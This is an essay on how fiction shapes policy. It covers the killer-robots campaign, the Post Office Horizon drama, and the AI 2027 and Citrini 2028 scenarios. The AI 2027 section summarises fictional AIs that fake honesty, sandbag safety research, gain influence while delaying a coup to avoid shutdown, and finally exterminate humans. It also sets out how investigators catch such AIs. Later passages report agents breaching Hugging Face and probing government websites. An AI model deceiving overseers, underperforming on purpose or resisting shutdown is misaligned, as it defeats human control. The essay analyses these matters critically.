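### Campaigners who avoided the Terminator

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons, and its name might make it seem like an attempt to turn science fiction into law. Carpenter tested this impression in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) by interviewing leading campaigners and observing key campaign events. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), which she wrote for Good Authority, had already reported much of what she saw.

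She found that science fiction had been an obstacle at first. Journalists were already illustrating articles about military robots with the Terminator in 2007. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, asked established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. The campaign did not begin until 2013.

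By then the campaigners had decided that they couldn't escape the comparison with films, so they adopted the name "killer robots" to get attention. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared this to turning an insult into armour. Otherwise they tried to look as little like a film as possible. Their mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham, and with governments and military lawyers they talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and the laws of war. When delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* during the sessions. Defenders of the weapons were the ones who brought up science fiction, to make the campaign look hysterical.

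Carpenter writes that the campaign "generally" avoided such comparisons, but there were exceptions. In February 2014 its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and that May she wrote another for Human Rights Watch on science fiction becoming reality. The campaigners evidently thought films were useful for reaching the public but a liability with diplomats.

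It is hard to say whether the films helped overall. They probably made the campaign easier to cover, but they may also have delayed it by several years. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, so there is no policy that the films could have caused. In Young and Carpenter's survey, a scary label did not make Americans more hostile to these weapons, which suggests that the campaign's name brought it attention but not agreement.

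### Mr Bates vs The Post Office

The clearest recent case is a drama about people blamed for a computer system's errors. From 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, used accounting software called Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran its branches responsible, and made them repay the money or prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people, some of whom went to prison.

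All of this was already public. *Computer Weekly* reported on the problems in 2009, and in 2019 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates won in the High Court. A public inquiry was also under way. But the courts were overturning convictions one by one, and after about three years they had cleared only around 100 people. At that rate, clearing the remaining 800 would have taken another 24 years.

ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* on the first four evenings of January 2024, and millions of people watched it. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the victims all at once. Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act that May, and Scotland passed its own version soon after. Paula Vennells, who had run the Post Office during some of the prosecutions, gave back an honour after more than a million people signed a petition.

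The officials were already concerned, and they would probably have cleared more people without the drama. In December 2023 the government's advisory board on compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions. But ministers had been reluctant to have Parliament overrule the courts. They changed their position within ten days of the first episode and acknowledged that the programme had increased the pressure on them. An election due within a year made it risky to ignore an angry public, but that had been equally true in December.

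The drama had three advantages that films about AI usually lack. Its victims were real, and many were available for interviews the next morning. The wrongdoer was an organisation that viewers could name, and a court had already ruled against it. The remedy was ready, needed no new technology, and hardly anyone who knew the facts opposed it. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were already there, and the drama supplied the political mood.

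The remedy was also narrow. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which had made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. The 2024 Act did not change this presumption, and the government did not ask for views on changing it until January 2025. Most of the viewers who demanded justice for the sub-postmasters probably never heard of the rule, which could affect future victims of faulty software.

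| Film and policy | Was the official already concerned? | Documented path? | Does the policy match? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, NSDD-145 | Not Reagan, as far as we know, but his experts were | Strong | On hacking, but not on machines in control | Probably, but later |
| *The Day After*, INF Treaty | Yes | Weak | Partly | Probably |
| *Mission: Impossible*, 2023 order | Yes | Weak | Slightly | Almost certainly |
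| *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, 2024 Act | Yes | Strong | Almost exactly | Partly, and much more slowly |

### Has a film about AI and jobs done the same?

No film about AI and jobs seems to have a comparable record. No official is known to have asked a general or a labour minister whether the events of *Player Piano*, *Manna* or *Elysium* could really happen. The worker protections in Biden's order can be traced to unions and civil rights groups. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking for almost five months.

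One explanation is that such films are rare, but the Post Office case suggests others. Some people who have lost work to AI could name the executive who dismissed them, but dismissing people because software is cheaper is usually legal, so there would usually be no court ruling against the employer before the film came out. Viewers also disagree about the remedy. Almost everyone wanted to clear the sub-postmasters, whereas a wage floor, a tax on AI companies and a share of the profits each have serious opponents. A drama about the warehouse pickers would have a better chance of changing a law if it followed a real group of workers with one specific demand, such as a right to see the data that a system uses to discipline them.

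Even a successful story about work can lead to a law about something else. Upton Sinclair wrote the novel *The Jungle* (1906) to expose how Chicago's meatpacking companies exploited immigrant workers, but readers were more upset about what went into their meat. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, and within months Congress passed laws on meat inspection and the purity of food and drugs. It did not set a federal minimum wage until 1938.

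## What happened when "AI 2027" and "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" were read as forecasts?

Scenario fiction, with its dates, charts and footnotes, is easier to mistake for nonfiction than a novel like *The Jungle* is. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a takeover story in the form of a forecast. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published on 22 February 2026, is an economic story in the form of a financial memo. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were aiming for accuracy. Many readers treated both works as forecasts, even though Citrini and Shah said they were not predicting anything.

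### How AI 2027 gets from better programmers to extinction

"AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps make the next.

- **Early 2026:** With help from Agent-1, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster, so a week's work yields what used to take a week and a half.
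- **February 2027:** Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and both governments start to treat AI as an arms race.
- **March 2027:** Agent-3 outdoes the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but progress only quadruples, partly because experiments still need computing power. Agent-3 no longer reasons in English, so people can't read its thoughts.
- **September 2027:** Agent-4 outdoes every human AI researcher. Its 300,000 copies make about a year's progress in algorithms every week.

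Agent-4 has the wrong aims because OpenBrain mostly rewarded it for succeeding at hard tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check. It learned to look honest while wanting to continue its research and gain influence. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose.

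A whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 in both, but in opposite directions, so two changed votes would have led to the other ending.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power through ordinary lobbying, giving excellent advice, trading favours and becoming indispensable to senior officials. By December 2027 it could attempt a coup, but it waits because people might still shut it down, whereas Skynet attacks as soon as its operators try to shut it down. The American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to build up arms, and then to sign a peace deal that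 replaces both AIs with a joint successor. The successor secretly serves the AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a weaker model that has to reason in readable English, and the president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power to protect its lead. Humanity survives and poverty ends, but a very small group of people controls the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that this ending was harder to write than the other because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The students in Budapest also found good futures harder to describe.

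Job loss barely matters in either ending of "AI 2027". Both contain almost the same passage, in which people lose their jobs but AIs in government manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". This is a very large assumption about politics, and "AI 2027" covers it in a few lines.

### Who read it

When Rodriguez and Cox introduced the team's next scenario online, they said that millions of people had read *AI 2027*. One reason was a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Its headline announced "Total A.I. Domination", and one of Douthat's opening questions was when Skynet would be fully operational. Many people therefore learned of *AI 2027* through references to the Terminator, which it was written to replace.

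Six weeks after "AI 2027" was published, Kokotajlo said in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) that he now thought 2028 more likely than 2027. He said the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that such events would be quite bad for humanity. When Douthat asked what people without jobs would do all day, Kokotajlo guessed that they would protest and that companies and governments would "buy them off with handouts".

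Vice President JD Vance discussed the scenario in an interview with Douthat later that month. He said he worried about the subject and had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He was less worried about jobs, and pointed out that cash machines had not eliminated bank tellers.

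A campaigner for a pause could be pleased that a vice president was willing to discuss one, or dismayed that he immediately thought of China, as OpenBrain's executives do in the story. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Under the four tests in the previous section, there is good evidence that an official read the scenario, but no documented link between his reading it and any decision.

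### What critics said, and how the authors graded themselves

Some criticism was about the title. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their most likely single year, while their medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later. The most likely year can be well before the median. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 an 18% chance, 2028 14%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%. Her most likely year would be 2027 and her median 2030, and she would see an 82% chance that the year in the title was wrong.

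Other critics went after the mathematics. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model behind the dates, which uses the length of task that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

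In the model, AI can therefore complete tasks of unlimited length after 40 months, whether it started with tasks of one minute or one hour. Defenders can answer that the curve has to bend upwards somewhere, since people have no fixed longest task either, but the formula builds in a date by which that must happen. Titotal also noticed that a curve on the website didn't come from the model. The authors admitted the mistake and replaced the graph, and separately changed the forecast in ways that pushed its median back by a year and a half.

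Douthat doubted that the physical world could change so quickly. Even if a superintelligence designs a robot plumber, somebody needs land, permits and supply chains to build the factory, and he thought five to ten years was more likely. Kokotajlo thought that competition with China would persuade a president to cut the red tape. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives its AIs astonishing technology but leaves everyone else nearly defenceless. He argued that a world that can cure most diseases in 2029 should be better at stopping an engineered one in 2030. This is a good objection to the plot but a weaker one to the underlying worry, because in the story the same AI also runs the medicine and the defences.

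In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions "AI 2027" made for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer due in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. That is a respectable result for a story that many people dismissed as science fiction. But 2025 was easier to predict than later years because the scenario mostly extended existing trends. The takeover depends on what happens once AI greatly speeds up its own development, which the grades can't test yet.

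### A memo from June 2028

Citrini and Shah (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, wrote as analysts looking back from June 2028. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38%. The fictional crisis develops in a loop:

1. AI agents learn to do the work of software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies lay people off, and profit margins rise.
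2. The companies spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs.
3. Professionals who have lost good salaries spend less. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs with still more AI.
4. Loans fail. Software firms such as Zendesk can't repay their debts because customers now build their own software, and people with excellent credit records fall behind on their mortgages.

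Suppose an engineer earning $180,000 a year pays $4,500 a month on her mortgage, and her bank considers her a very safe borrower. If she loses her job and can only find one that pays $70,000, the mortgage will take more than three quarters of her income before tax. A bank with thousands of customers like her would have a problem that did not show up in its records.

Citrini and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that enriches the owners of computers but never circulates among consumers. As in *Manna*, the AI always does what its owners ask, but the story is told from an investor's point of view. In one episode, competent programmers copy the delivery company DoorDash in a few weeks and pass 90–95% of each delivery fee to the drivers, which benefits the drivers but hurts DoorDash's shareholders.

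The preface to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reproduced by OODA Loop, describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". The essay ends by returning the reader to February 2026, when there is still time to prepare, according to Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded it. Ruohang Feng, a software founder who published a shortened version, wrote that the original had reportedly passed 20 million views on X within a day or so.

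### The Monday after

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 800 points, or roughly 1.6%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" was only one possible cause of the market's fall. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of Donald Trump's tariffs, and he had responded with steep new ones. The European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and investors were worried about an American attack on Iran. IBM's shares fell about 13% that day, but Anthropic had just announced that its coding tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers depend on. There is better evidence of the essay's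 influence in the shares of companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express, which fell much further than the market, even though new tariffs would not obviously hurt a food-delivery app more than a manufacturer.

Investors could sell without believing the story. Suppose the essay raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash from 2% to 4%. Their expected loss would grow by 0.02 × 38%, or about 0.8%, which is half of that day's fall in the Dow. A trader might also sell without changing her mind, because she expected others to read the essay and sell.

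### The rebuttals

The market-making firm Citadel Securities responded within days with a report by its strategist Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the report's arguments, which vary in strength.

Flight started with current data, citing an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over a year and a survey that found daily use of generative AI at work "unexpectedly stable". These figures count against the claim that software engineering jobs were already collapsing, but they can't show what will happen by 2028. The 11% rise is also hard to interpret without the starting level, because postings for programmers had fallen a long way after 2022.

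He then argued that adoption would be slow. He thought Citrini and Shah had assumed that because AI can help to improve AI, businesses will adopt it at the same accelerating rate. New technologies normally spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining uses become less profitable. This is probably his best argument about timing. But adoption can still be very fast in the middle of an S-curve. Streaming, for example, wiped out video rental shops within a few years.

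The cost of computing might also limit how many workers AI replaces. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies now use, so the price of computing would rise, and employers would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a person. The strength of this limit depends on how much cheaper the machine is to start with. If an AI system does a $30 task for $3 of computing, the price of computing would have to rise tenfold before the employer went back to hiring.

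Flight's central objection was that profits don't vanish. If AI lets firms produce more cheaply, prices fall and customers can buy more, while owners spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. He argued that Citrini's crisis would require wages to collapse completely and owners to spend nothing.

That overstates it a little. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earned $100,000 and spent $90,000. It pays $20,000 for AI, all of which the supplier spends, and keeps $80,000. If the worker finds a job at half the pay and spends $45,000, total spending won't fall as long as the owners spend or invest at least $25,000 of their $80,000, which seems likely. If she finds no work and spends $10,000 of her savings, they have to spend or invest at least $60,000 to prevent a fall. Spending can fall even when the owners spend a good deal, but only if many people stay out of work and much of the profit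 is neither spent nor invested.

Finally, Flight thought that AI, like Microsoft Office, would often help workers instead of replacing them. He recalled that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour week. Keynes was right about productivity, but people wanted more goods and services and kept working. Kokotajlo told Douthat that a sufficiently general AI could do the new jobs too, and Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument.

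Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, partly defended Citrini in the *Financial Times*, citing what the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Cheaper production did not quickly make workers richer, so the sequence Flight describes can take two generations. But Britain's economy didn't collapse during the pause. Factory owners received the gains and invested their profits, much as Flight says owners do, so the period is a better precedent for the first half of *Manna* than for a crash.

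The economics writer Noah Smith called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" a scary bedtime story, a label soon repeated in eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Smith's main complaint was that Citrini and Shah had no explicit economic model. The essay lists many things that go wrong, but readers can't find the assumption that turns trouble in some industries into an economy-wide collapse, or see how changing that assumption would change the outcome.

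In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman expected AI to disrupt some businesses but not to reduce total spending, since lower prices would leave other people with more to spend. He thought the one exception would be if the losers were deep in debt, because they might then cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He found no evidence for this, but the failing mortgages and software loans in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" are meant to show how it could happen, so the dispute ought to be settled on this point. Today's low default rates can't settle it, because the memo is about borrowers who depend on their salaries to keep up with their payments.

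The 2020 recession gives some reason to side with Krugman. American unemployment rose to almost 15% that April, higher than in the memo, but no wave of mortgage defaults followed, because Congress sent people money and let many borrowers postpone payments. A crisis like Citrini's could therefore happen only if the government failed to act for a long time. In the memo, politicians are still arguing about how to support displaced workers while incomes fall.

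| | *AI 2027* | *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Deceives its makers | Obeys its owners |
| The economy | Booms, right up to extinction in one ending | Produces more while spending collapses |
| People who lose their jobs | Live well on government payments | Can't pay their mortgages |
| What governments do | Share the gains generously | Argue for too long |
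| What the authors claimed for it | Their best guess | A possibility worth preparing for |

Both scenarios begin with AI replacing programmers, but then make opposite assumptions about what governments will do for people who lose their jobs. Neither gives much of an argument for its assumption.

### How they compare with late 2026

Some of what *AI 2027* describes for late 2026 is close to what has happened. It gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion for the year. In August 2026, the Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, though that is a current rate and not a total for the year. *AI 2027* also describes turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers, though their paper's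 title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

*AI 2027* was less accurate about how AI would misbehave. It predicted that obvious incidents would fade after 2024 and that the serious deception would stay hidden inside one company until the autumn of 2027. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced the breach within days. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI then paused training of its latest models in September, after disclosing that agents had probed American government websites. In the story, nobody slows down until after a leak and a public outcry. OpenAI paused on less evidence of hidden aims, although nobody knows how long such pauses will last. Real systems have so far been clumsier than the story's Agent-4, and their clumsy incidents may give people a warning that the characters never get.

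It is too early to judge the Citrini memo, which puts the stock market's peak in October 2026 and the crash after it. A rising market now fits its story as well as it fits Flight's. The start of the loop is easier to check, and if it has begun, it is moving slowly. In the memo, layoffs raise margins across the economy, but McKinsey found in August 2026 that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit had stayed at 37% for a year. Some companies, such as Block, have cut staff and credited AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment.

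### Was it another War of the Worlds?

Krugman compared the reaction to Citrini's memo with the reaction to Orson Welles's CBS radio broadcast of 30 October 1938, which presented H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* as news bulletins about a Martian invasion. In his account, thousands of people fled their homes, packed churches and jammed switchboards because the Depression and the approach of war had made them anxious. He thought investors in February 2026 were similarly uneasy about tariffs and Iran.

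Historians doubt that Orson Welles's 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast caused a mass panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed out in 2013 that when a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening, only 2% were listening to Welles, and nobody described the programme as news. They argue that newspapers inflated scattered reports because radio was taking their advertising. The figure of about a million frightened listeners comes from a 1940 study by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, which relied heavily on interviews with people chosen because the broadcast had scared them. A. Brad Schwartz, who read the letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the federal regulator, found that some listeners really were frightened, but that far fewer fled than the legend suggests.

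The comparison is therefore weaker than Krugman makes it, and the audiences also differed in what they believed. In 1938, listeners who tuned in late could be frightened because they thought the invasion was happening. Readers of a memo dated June 2028 knew that its 10.2% unemployment rate was imagined. An investor who sold DoorDash may only have changed her estimate of a risk, or guessed what other investors would do.

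The 1938 broadcast is more useful as a warning about press coverage. Newspapers reported some frightened phone calls as a national panic, which people still cite as fact. In 2026 reporters had a fall in the market and a vivid essay from the day before, and "fiction crashes market" is a better story than "shares fall on several worries". The essay probably did move some shares, but later accounts may exaggerate its effect on the whole market.

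### What the report format adds

Dates and figures make a story checkable. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade "AI 2027" because it included predictions for 2025. No one can do that for *The Terminator*, although Cameron did give a date for the war. Citrini's readers could look up how much debt Zendesk had, whereas novelists don't have to get such details right and their readers seldom check. Writing in this form also forces authors to make decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, say that having to be concrete made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed.

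The same details make a guess look like knowledge. "Unemployment will rise sharply" sounds like an opinion, while 10.2% sounds like a statistic, although nobody measured it or calculated it from a model. A forecaster's view covers a range of possible outcomes, but a story can follow only one or two of them. Readers may also forget the disclaimer "a scenario, not a prediction" before they forget the rest of the story.

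Financial scenarios carry a further danger because a writer can bet on a market fall that her own story causes, so readers should ask what she owns. With takeover scenarios, readers might act out the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a footnote to *AI 2027* that they hoped their story would not come true and were "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a president who reads that stopping AI development is impossible because China is only two months behind might conclude that he can't stop either.

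Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is partly an answer to this, since it describes what they think should happen. The United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the authors recommend such a deal in reality. They hope slowing down would reduce the risks of losing control of AI, concentration of power and mass job loss. The plan treats takeover and economic harm as parts of one problem, which *AI 2027* did only in passing.

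A dated scenario can discredit its own warning when the date passes. "AI 2027" includes this problem in its race ending, where by 2028 people laugh at the AI safety community because the disasters it predicted have not happened, and so nobody listens while Agent-5 takes over. If January 2028 arrives without a superhuman AI, Kokotajlo and colleagues can point out that they had moved their estimate to 2028 within weeks of publication, but many more people will remember the title than the revision.
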